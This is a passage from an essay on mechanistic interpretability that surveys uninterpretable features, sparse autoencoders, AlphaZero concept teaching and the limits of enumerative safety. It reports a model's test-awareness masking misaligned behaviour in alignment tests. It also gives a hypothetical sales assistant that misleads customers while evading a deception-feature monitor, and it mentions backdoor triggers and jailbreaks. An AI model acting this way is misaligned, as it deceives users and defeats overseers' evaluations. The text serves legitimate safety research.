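Smith thought such an experiment was possible, because a useful mechanism that did not fit the model of atoms would be evidence against linearity. The corresponding evidence against the monosemanticity assumption would be an atom that had a clear function but that nobody could interpret. However, "nobody could interpret it" can mean several things.

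### Unnamed, learnable or out of reach

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the set of human concepts changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had many concepts about hunting that nobody understands today. A feature can therefore become interpretable, or stop being interpretable, without any change in the network.

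We can distinguish three degrees of difficulty:

- **Not yet named.** People already have the ideas they need to describe the feature, but nobody has put the description together.
- **Learnable with effort.** No existing concept fits, but people could acquire one through study or practice.
- **Beyond human grasp.** Nobody could acquire the concept, whatever training and tools they had.

If Cammarata's recent count is roughly right, most neurons in GPT-2 XL were in the first group in 2023, and people only needed better tools and a closer look to interpret them. Smith's loop counter would also belong there, since programmers have the concept of a counter and would only have to discover that the network uses one.

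Researchers can show that a concept is learnable by teaching it to just one person. It is much harder to show that a concept belongs to the third group, those beyond human grasp, because researchers would have to rule out every future method of teaching it, and a series of failed attempts cannot do that.

### The case for looking beyond human concepts

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that researchers should search for features that match no human concept. They call the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses M, and the subset that people can adequately interpret H. The remainder is

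X = M \ H

The members of X are called "xeno-representations", another term for uninterpretable features. An internal structure belongs to M only if it reliably tracks some regularity across contexts and takes part in the model's computation. This excludes arbitrary patterns in the activations.

These definitions do not show that X has any members, and whether a feature belongs to X depends on how precise an interpretation must be to count as "adequate". Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. People might call this "expectation violation", but the model might be tracking something more precise.

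An odd collection of inputs is not enough to put a feature in X either. The inputs of the cat-and-car neuron seemed just as odd until Cammarata reinterpreted the neuron. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples and present X as something to search for.

### Why researchers mostly find familiar concepts

Researchers keep finding familiar features in neural networks, which may seem surprising if networks can represent so many different things. Pierucci and colleagues call this a "Fermi paradox", after the question of why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life if the universe has so many places for it. They answer that most methods search for human concepts.

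In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), for example, researchers collect pictures that show a concept, such as a basketball, and others that do not. They run both sets through an image classifier, record the activations at one layer, and fit a boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary. The researchers then check whether moving the activations along this vector changes the classifier's output.

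Freiesleben points out that researchers can't use this method to discover a non-human concept, because they would need examples of it first. Even with a human concept, the vector may represent something else. For instance, if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the vector meant to represent "basketball" may represent "orange".

Labels can also make a network seem more familiar than it is. Network dissection, which Räz criticised for its fixed list of labels, scores each match by taking the overlap between the region that activates a unit and the labelled region, and dividing it by the total area that the two regions cover. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 8, the score is 8 / 192, or about 4.2%. According to Freiesleben, this would be enough for the unit to count as a detector of the concept, because the threshold was 4%. The best examples shown scored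 at most 30%.

This explains well why label-based studies would miss uninterpretable features, but it applies less well to sparse autoencoders, which learn their atoms without labels. Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers still commonly judge the atoms by whether they can label them. That is true, but the unlabeled atoms remain in the dictionary, and anyone can study them. Because of the bias, we can't infer from the many familiar findings that X is empty, but the bias isn't a reason to think that X is large.

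### An argument from the number of possible properties

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let Z be the set of internal states that a network could have at one point in its computation. Each property of these states corresponds to the subset of Z containing exactly the states that have it. If Z is infinite, it has more subsets than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

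The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. A description is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all descriptions in a numbered list. We can also pick an infinite sequence of states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. We then define a new property that z₁ has exactly when it lacks the property in description 1, z₂ has exactly when it lacks the property in description 2, and so on. The new property differs from each described property on at least one state, so no description on the list fits it.

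The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on networks. Almost all of these subsets are arbitrary collections of states that no network tracks, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite. If Z has N states, there are 2ᴺ properties, and each can be described by a finite list of the states that have it.

Pierucci and colleagues therefore consider the length of a feature's description. Describing an arbitrary property may take one bit for every state. A layer with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, so nobody could write that list down. But a feature that the network computes can't be arbitrary in this way. If the feature is a direction, 4,096 numbers and a threshold are enough to specify which states have it. Specifying which texts activate it also requires the model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about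 8 billion weights, or roughly 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

Every feature of a real network therefore has a finite description that fits on a memory card, but that description is useless to a reader. Reading the model's weights at one per second, without stopping, would take about 250 years, and the reader would probably still not know what the feature was for.

Similar reasoning applies to the universal approximation theorems that Pierucci and colleagues cite. These theorems show that large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, whether or not people can make sense of them. But they don't establish which of these functions a network will learn in training.

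It is more useful to ask whether a feature has a description that is both short and meaningful, because a description can be one without the other. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". This description is short and clear, but it doesn't explain why a model would use the feature. A classifier might also add up 400 weak clues that a picture shows a sweater, each easy to understand. We would know what the total was for, but any accurate description of when it was high would be long.

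Whether a feature has a short description also depends on the available vocabulary. The term "prime number" replaces a sentence of explanation, and new words could do the same for features of networks. If a feature is uninterpretable because its description is too long, people might learn to interpret it once they have names for its parts. We can't tell from the mathematics how often this would work, so we need to look at actual cases.

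### Patterns in images that people do not use

Some of the earliest evidence came from image classifiers. In 2014, researchers added noise too faint for people to see to a picture of a panda, and a classifier then identified the animal as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that this happens because classifiers learn some patterns that predict what a picture shows but that people do not use. Freiesleben discusses this explanation. Another is that the classifier had learned something useless.

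In their best-known experiment, they changed pictures very slightly so that a classifier would give a wrong answer, and then relabelled each picture with that answer. A picture that looked like a dog to any person might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on these pictures did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The visible dogs could not have taught it to recognise cats, so the faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

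Freiesleben gives the simpler example of a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. The network could use their shapes, which define the two classes, or other clues that people use, such as pleats and shoelaces. It could use accidental patterns in the dataset, such as the background. It could also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, perhaps because other clues are more reliable and easier to see from a distance. Networks often do well on new tasks after a little extra training, which suggests that they have learned more than the accidental patterns in one dataset.

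These findings are good evidence that networks use features that people don't use, which is a weaker claim than that people can't interpret those features. People can't see infrared light, but they understand it well because they have instruments that detect it. Similarly, a researcher could amplify a faint pattern until it became visible, or measure where in a picture it occurs. Later work has begun to characterise the patterns. According to Freiesleben, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found that networks attend more to complex textures than to shapes, and more to local shapes than to overall ones. "Local texture" is a familiar idea, even if it doesn't describe any one pattern precisely.

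Some errors may involve only familiar features. Freiesleben argues that models often fail to learn which features should take priority. If the fur in a picture looks slightly like a gibbon's but the animal is clearly shaped like a panda, the classifier should go by the shape. If it gives too much weight to the fur, it makes a strange mistake using a feature that humans can recognize.

Freiesleben nevertheless speculates that there are probably many more concepts useful for prediction that people don't use than ones they do. This seems plausible for images, because people use only a small part of the information in them. Whether people could in principle understand these concepts remains an open question. Most of the known patterns seem to be ones that people haven't named or could learn, and none has been shown to be impossible for people to understand.

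### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess allows a more direct test, because strong players can try to learn a machine's concepts and researchers can measure whether they succeed. AlphaZero, the program behind Smith's example of tacit knowledge, suits this test because it learned only from games against itself, so its concepts need not match those of human players.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. To find a concept, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v such that

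v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the list of activations for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ is the list for the corresponding position in the rejected line. z⁺ must lie at least as far along v as z⁻. The method favours directions with few non-zero entries. It avoids the main limitation of TCAV because nobody has to say in advance what the concept means.

Such a search can produce many directions of no interest. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the study, describes two filters for removing them. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers used example positions to train a version of AlphaZero that did not yet know the concept, and kept the concept only if this student then chose better moves in new positions that involved it. The second tested for novelty by checking whether patterns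 from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from human games.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better in the final test than in the first. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people currently lack but can learn. However, one concept in the study was not successfully taught.

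This is the best evidence that people can learn some features with effort, but it comes from only four grandmasters, who might have improved by learning AlphaZero's general preferences and not a particular concept. The teachability filter also removed any concept that another network could not learn from examples. Concepts that are especially hard to teach may never have reached the grandmasters, just as label-based methods miss concepts without labels.

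A player can also choose the right move without being able to explain it. Freiesleben counts a concept as human only if someone can communicate effectively about it. A grandmaster who reliably finds AlphaZero's moves but can't say what the positions have in common has acquired a skill, but perhaps not yet a human concept. A concept that a grandmaster fails to learn may be beyond human grasp, or the grandmaster may have needed more examples, a better explanation or more time.

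The table places the main cases.

| Case | What people lacked or lack | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata has since described | A description | Not yet named in 2023 |
| Smith's loop counter (hypothetical) | Knowledge of the procedure that uses it | Not yet named |
| Predictive textures in images | The habit of using them, and often the ability to see them | Not yet named or learnable |
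| AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters picked up | A matching chess concept | Learnable with effort |
| The AlphaZero concept that did not get across | Unknown | Unsettled |
| A structure that people can only locate and measure, as Pierucci and colleagues imagine (hypothetical) | Any account of what it represents | Beyond human grasp, if it exists |

### Are language models different?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so human categories are among the most useful regularities for them to learn. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a model's features should therefore overlap largely with human concepts. The overlap need not be complete, since a model may also build intermediate quantities that help it predict text but that no writer had in mind.

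Researchers disagree about whether features become easier or harder for humans to interpret as models grow. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites a review by Bereska and Gavves, which found no principled reason why an autoencoder's features should be interpretable and suggested that they might become less so in larger models. Ronge and colleagues note that this conflicts with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different cognitive systems, including people and language models, converge on similar concepts. If that hypothesis is true, larger models should use concepts that are more familiar to people.

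The training objective may matter more than size. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which agents learned to cooperate and invented their own signals. In one, the agents did their task almost perfectly, but people found the signals hard to interpret. In another, agents started with human language and drifted away from it when the reward depended only on success at the task. These results are indirect evidence because they concern messages between agents, not internal features. But they suggest that uninterpretable features are more likely when a model learns from the results of its actions, as AlphaZero did, than when it learns to imitate human writing.

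### How to identify a feature without interpreting it

Researchers can study something before they know what it means. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to research on animal communication. A model called TweetyBERT learned to pick out notes, syllables and phrases from recordings of canary song, although nobody gave it labels or a translation. They propose that researchers look for three properties in a candidate feature:

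1. They can find it reliably across a defined set of contexts.
2. Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself remains stable.

The second property needs careful experiments, because almost any large change to the activations will affect the output. Let Z be the strength of the candidate and Y some measurable result. The researchers compare

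P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) with P(Y | do(Z = z))

The word "do" means that the researchers set the strength themselves instead of waiting for inputs on which it happens to be higher. Suppose Y is whether a model opens a calendar, which it does on 20% of a set of prompts. Strengthening the candidate raises this to 45%, while adding random directions of the same length instead gives an average of 22%. So 2 points of the 25-point increase seem to come from disturbing the model in general, and the other 23 seem specific to the candidate.

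Pierucci and colleagues also recommend checking that the text remains fluent, repeating the test in other contexts, and confirming the effect on data that was not used to find the candidate. Otherwise, someone who tries thousands of directions and thousands of possible effects will find some impressive matches by chance. When researchers remove a feature, they also have to justify the value they replace it with, since a strength of zero does not always mean that the feature is absent.

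To measure the evidence, they suggest a Bayes factor:

BF₁₀ = P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀)

D is the data from all the interventions. H₀ is a statistical model in which general disturbance and differences between contexts explain all the data, while H₁ also includes an effect specific to the candidate. A Bayes factor of 20 means that the data are 20 times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. It does not show what the feature means or how large the effect is, so researchers have to report the effect size separately.

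Real features may not pass such tests easily. Ronge and colleagues repeated some of Anthropic's steering experiments with published autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic results, but the effects depended strongly on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. An effect that appears only at one strength on a few prompts would be poor evidence for a stable feature, whether or not humans can interpret it.

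### What counts as a failed interpretation

The third property depends on how hard people have tried to interpret the candidate. An automatic label usually comes from passages that activate an atom strongly, and it would miss a loop counter, as we saw. Researchers should also examine weaker activations, what the candidate does to the output, and which parts of the network use it. They could ask specialists, since a chemist might easily recognise a feature that means nothing to an interpretability researcher. They could also try to teach the concept through examples, as Schut and colleagues did, because people may learn to recognise something before they can describe it.

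A natural language autoencoder, a recent method mentioned by Pierucci and colleagues, could measure numerically how much of the information in a model's activations can be put into words. It turns the activations into a written description and then reconstructs them from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description kept more of the information. If accuracy is high for most directions but stays low for one candidate, even with long descriptions, that direction may be hard to express in language.

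This measure could be wrong in both directions. A low score may mean only that the network writing the descriptions is not good enough. A high score may also be misleading, because training rewards the two halves for successful reconstruction, and they might come to use certain words as a private code. The description would then work for the second half but mislead a human reader. To check for this, researchers could test whether people or an unrelated model can predict the candidate's activity from the descriptions.

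### Uninterpretable feature or bad decomposition?

A candidate feature with a stable location and a specific causal effect may not be an uninterpretable feature, even if every attempt to interpret it fails. Researchers may have divided the network in the wrong place.

For example, suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1. Direction a makes text more formal, and direction b makes it mention rivers more often. A faulty method returns the single direction

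m = (a + b) / √2

If researchers push the activations along m by 2, they add about 1.41 of each direction, and the text becomes more formal and mentions more rivers. This happens reliably in many contexts, but not with random directions of the same length. The passages that activate m most strongly might include a royal decree, a fishing story and a treaty about a shared river. Different labelling methods would produce different labels, and none would fit well. The direction m therefore has all three properties, although the network contains nothing that people cannot understand.

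The same problem affects an idea from Pierucci and colleagues. They ask what lies halfway between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and suggest that people may have no concept for it. If the two representations add together, the midpoint is half of each, and both parts are familiar. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that the existence of a midpoint proves nothing unless the model uses it. But steering towards the midpoint could have a consistent effect just because steering towards each part does.

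The "molecules" in Peng and colleagues' small dictionaries showed that mixtures of this kind are common enough to take seriously. Pierucci and colleagues count a related structure found by independent methods as evidence for a candidate. Such agreement makes the candidate less likely to be an artefact of one method, but two methods can share a bias. For example, several types of autoencoder might merge the same features because all of them are designed to produce sparse codes.

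One way to distinguish the cases is to change the suspected parts separately. If a alone makes the text more formal, b alone adds rivers, and the effect of m is roughly the sum, then m is a mixture. But suppose a later neuron computes

ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

where a and b now stand for the strengths of the two directions. If either strength is 1 and the other is 0, the neuron's output is 0. If both are 1, the output is 0.5. The effect of the combination is then more than the sum of its parts, so at least this neuron responds to the combination as such. That would not make the combination uninterpretable, since "formal writing about rivers" is easy to understand, but it would show that the network uses it.

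Researchers can also examine how later parts of the network read a and b, without understanding either direction. Suppose one neuron has weights of 0.9 for a and 0 for b, and another has 0 and 0.7. The network uses the two directions separately, so m was a poor choice of unit. Suppose instead that every part that reads a and b weights them equally, with 0.6 for each in one neuron and 0.3 for each in another. The network then responds only to their sum, so m is the better unit, and researchers imposed the distinction between a and b.

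These tests work only for parts that somebody has thought of. A candidate might be a mixture of forty directions that nobody has tried, so failing to split it does not prove that it is a single feature. Comparing many decompositions of the same network would give stronger evidence. Researchers would first fix the data, the purpose, the permitted error and the length of the description. They would then rank the decompositions by how well each predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs, and measure how well people can understand the parts only after that.

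If the decompositions that predict best are also the easiest to understand, and puzzling parts tend to disappear as prediction improves, most of those parts were probably artefacts. But a part that nobody can interpret is probably a real feature that people do not yet understand if it remains in the best decomposition and replacing it with understandable parts always makes the predictions worse or the description much longer. Teaching experiments could then test whether anyone can learn it.

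## What the dispute changes for research and safety claims

A feature that nobody can interpret would be a serious obstacle to enumerative safety, the plan to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking each one. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith traces this plan to *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*. Many other uses of interpretability need much less than a complete list of features.

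### What enumerative safety needs

Tests of a model's behaviour cover only the inputs that someone has tried, whereas a complete list of features could in principle support a claim about every input. Suppose researchers list a model's features, find none for hiding mistakes in its own work, and conclude that it will never hide them. This follows only if:

- the model stores everything relevant explicitly, in features;
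- the researchers have found every feature;
- they have understood every feature correctly.

The positions in the dispute conflict with different parts of this argument.

| Position | Does the model store everything relevant in features? | Can researchers find them all? | Can people understand them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature hypothesis | Yes | Perhaps, with a large enough dictionary | Yes |
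| Some knowledge is tacit | No | A complete list would still leave this knowledge out | Not at issue |
| Some codes are nonlinear | Yes, but not always as atoms | Not by searching only for directions | Possibly |
| Features depend on the purpose of the description | Possibly | No, because there is no single complete list | Possibly |
| Networks have one set of true atoms | Yes | The common ones, but perhaps not the rare ones | Not at issue |
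| Some features are uninterpretable | Possibly | Possibly | No |

Even if the strong feature hypothesis is true, a complete list of a model's features would not show that the model is safe unless it included an account of how the features interact. A model may have features for spotting software flaws, writing code and sending messages that are each harmless alone, and still use them together to attack a computer.

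### Finding a danger and ruling one out

Smith contrasts exhaustive guarantees with existence proofs, which only have to show that a model represents a particular thing. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is enough for an existence proof.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a good example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could learn that the 0% was misleading without knowing the model's other features, but they had to check that the misbehaviour was not a side effect of the intervention, which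 Google DeepMind considers a central difficulty of such work.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because a goal can be tacit. Smith points out that we can understand many animals as pursuing the goal of spreading their genes, although nothing inside them represents that goal. Instead, they have many separate behaviours that together serve it fairly well.

A language model could have a deceptive tendency of the same kind. Suppose a shopping assistant that was rewarded for sales during training has learned to begin with a product's strengths, answer questions about faults with general remarks about quality, and stop before mentioning the drawbacks. These habits mislead customers, but no atom represents misleading them. The model may also have a "deception" atom that is active when it reads about a con artist but inactive when it writes to customers, so someone who monitored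 only that atom would miss the problem.

Other atoms might still help. If the assistant avoids mentioning that a heater overheats, an "overheating" atom may be active even though the answer omits it, and a researcher could look for such mismatches. More elaborate deception may be easier to find, because a model that tells several people different but consistent lies probably has to keep track of what each of them believes. This is only a guess, however, and Smith's chess example shows that the reasons for a plan can be spread across a whole search.

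### Features too rare to find

Even if every fact had its own feature, researchers might never find them all. Anthropic had found 13 million features, and Olah estimated that it had missed at least a hundred times as many, or at least 1.3 billion. He compared the missing features to dark matter and suggested that the vast majority of features may be rare. Without a breakthrough in efficiency, researchers may be unable to find features rarer than some limit.

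If each list of activations has 4,096 numbers, storing the directions of 1.3 billion atoms takes more than 5 trillion numbers. Learning rare features also requires a lot of training data. If a feature is active on one token in 10 billion, an autoencoder has to process 10 trillion tokens to encounter it about a thousand times.

The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues shows the effect of rarity on a small scale. They placed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies ranging from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the Top-k type recovered 43%. Almost all the features that the four types recovered were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, the Top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9%, but the other three still found almost none, so rarity was not the only difficulty.

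Olah's number depends on the strong view, because a model that combines general atoms does not need a separate feature for each place it knows about. If three of 200 general atoms are active at a time, there are more than 1.3 million possible combinations. Such a model could know about a vast number of places with far fewer features, and some of the features counted as dark matter would not exist.

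Olah notes that the rare features, if they exist, matter less because they are uncommon. This is true for a model's average performance, but not for a safety guarantee. Someone could train a model to misbehave only when it reads a secret phrase, and the feature for that phrase would rarely be active. Researchers therefore can't treat the features they have found as a random sample of all features.

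### What interpretability scores measure

Researchers often compare autoencoders by how understandable their atoms are. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scores each atom by the share of new passages for which a language model, given the atom's label, correctly predicts whether the atom is active. As Smith objected, this practice assumes monosemanticity. An autoencoder would therefore lose points for correctly isolating a loop counter.

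The tests on random Pythia networks showed that autoencoders can also get high scores when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights, including one that kept the trained word embeddings and one from before training began. As a control, they ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by new random numbers every time the token appeared. They trained autoencoders with 32 active atoms on each version and scored 100 atoms per autoencoder.

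In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models. The control's low scores fit the explanation that autoencoders trained on random networks learn atoms for single words, which are easy to label. One atom from an untrained network, for example, was active on the word "papers".

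Heap and colleagues measured how specific the atoms were by their entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of an atom's total activation that falls on token t in the passages that activate it most strongly. An atom active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract atoms. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had atoms with both high entropy and high scores.

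A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from random networks. Their entropy results still suggest that many atoms of trained networks are meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues tried the opposite, randomising part of the autoencoder and leaving the language model intact. In one version, every atom had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. Its atoms scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The constraint leaves considerable room for learning, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction that training favours. When the researchers froze the random encoder weights,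 only about 30% of the atoms scored above 0.7.

An average over all atoms can also hide low scores among the atoms that are active most often. In an extreme example from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 99,000 atoms each respond to one pair of neighbouring tokens and score 1, while another 1,000 do nearly all the reconstruction and score 0.5. The average is 0.995, but if a typical token activates one atom of the first kind and 49 of the second, its active atoms average only 0.51. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting scores by how often each atom is active, which better reflects what a researcher would see on ordinary text.

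### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

A more direct test of a method is whether it helps with a task people already care about. In 2025 Smith and colleagues compared autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, s = w·h + b, with weights learned from labelled examples. The autoencoder probes instead used the strengths of one to 50 atoms.

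The researchers expected a few meaningful atoms to generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. They tested this on new datasets, new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They measured the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

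The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single atoms did much worse, even on the training data. About 20 atoms combined could fit the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also lost relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, linear probes trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the originals. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to 0.039.

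The linear probe supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, since one direction separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. The atoms may have failed because harmful intent is not a basic concept for the model, in which case the probe combines many concepts, or because it is a basic concept that the autoencoder did not learn. Smith and colleagues could not tell which was right, and they doubted that a set of "true concepts" exists. Because of these results and similar ones from other teams, they gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

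The atoms did help to find a flaw in the data. One of the best atoms for distinguishing the two original datasets responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers corrected this before training the final probes, so the autoencoder had improved the training data for the probes it was being compared with. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could reveal such flaws about as well.

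By late 2025 the Google DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a measurable task related to a safety goal, try the simplest methods first, and judge a new method by whether it does better than those. Studying the change in Sonnet 4.5's test results was one such task, and autoencoders did not beat the simple steering direction on it. Robert Wiblin reported in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

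Judging methods by practical tests avoids much of the dispute over features. A method can pass even if its units are only approximations, and it can fail even if the network has true atoms, because it may not have found them. But researchers who take this approach give up hope of a guarantee that covers everything in the model.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 position paper, describes a similar role for autoencoders. It argues that the negative results concern tasks where researchers already know the concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, and that autoencoders are more promising for finding concepts nobody has thought to look for. An atom used this way only has to suggest a hypothesis that researchers can test by other means, so it doesn't have to be a true unit of the network. But researchers who explore by reading labels will still tend to pass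 over atoms that have no good label.

### The defence of complete reverse engineering

Some researchers think the pragmatic programme gives up too early. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical benefits of their theories. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability by task performance, they keep the methods that improve scores, whether or not those methods produce understanding.

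*An ambitious vision for interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It argues, among other things, that researchers can often think of several explanations for a model's behaviour that are hard to tell apart from the outside, and that knowing the mechanism would make them much easier to tell apart. The shopping assistant is such a case, since it could give the same answer whether it left out a product's faults because it lacked information about them or because it had learned not to mention them.

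The essay also cites progress on circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed the parts a simple task did not need. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts and had a few understandable connections. Sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says there is a long way to go before it explains the most powerful models.

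Gao and colleagues trained their model to have a structure that people can follow, so their success does not show that an ordinary model already has one. Their method could still make enumerative safety more realistic if developers were willing to use such models. But Google DeepMind sees no sign that the method will become efficient enough to use in leading systems.

Some critics doubt that people could completely understand a neural network, even in principle. A commenter on *an ambitious vision for interpretability* argued that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living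 things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are deterministic and built by people.

The objection about detail is strong against the idea that one person could understand a whole model at once. It is weaker if different people understand different parts and someone can look up any part when necessary, though dividing the work this way would not help with a part that nobody can understand.

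### New words and readouts in language

One response to features that have no name is to create names for them, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding until the word has the intended effect in a prompt. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another controlled their variety.

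New words could be very useful for concepts that people can learn. Russian, as Pierucci and colleagues mention, has separate words for lighter and darker blue, and an English speaker can learn the same distinction. If a feature has no adequate description, however, people could use a word for it only to activate the feature and observe the effects, without knowing what it represented. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish this, which they call designating a representation, from interpreting it. The demonstrations do not show whether new words can help people interpret representations they could otherwise only designate, because length and variety are familiar concepts.

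Natural language autoencoders turn activations into a written description and rebuild the activations from it. They could miss such a feature even when the description seems complete and the reconstruction scores well. Suppose the activations have a part of length 3 that represents a French contract, and a perpendicular part of length 1 that nobody can put into words. A description that captures only the contract accounts for 9/10 of the squared length, but the missing part might determine whether the model refuses a request. Researchers could check for this by subtracting the rebuilt activations from the original ones and testing whether the remainder affects behaviour.

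The description may also include details that aren't in the activations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the part of the system that writes the description can make things up, and that researchers can't trace which part of the activations led to a given statement. If an uninterpretable feature is active, the system still has to write a description, and a plausible but wrong one could be worse than none.

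The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead identifies patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to Pierucci and colleagues, these patterns make up only a specific part of the model's internal activity, called J-space, which can influence what the model says.

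The lens could therefore miss anything that affects the computation without making particular words more likely. Smith's loop counter might be an example, and people could understand it, so a feature can be interpretable without being in J-space. A feature in J-space is not guaranteed to be interpretable either, since it might raise the probability of "unless" and "however" in certain contexts, and those words would not explain what the contexts had in common. Something outside J-space is a good candidate for closer study if an intervention shows that it strongly affects behaviour.

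Pierucci and colleagues see a similar limit in safety monitoring, which relies on categories people can specify, such as deception or harmful intent. Researchers can't label examples of a concept that no one has, but they can label outcomes. If they record which of a model's actions later led to lost data, they can train a linear probe to predict such losses from the activations. The probe could use a feature that no one can describe, because people only need to recognise the harm to train it. It would be much less reliable for kinds of harm absent from the training examples.
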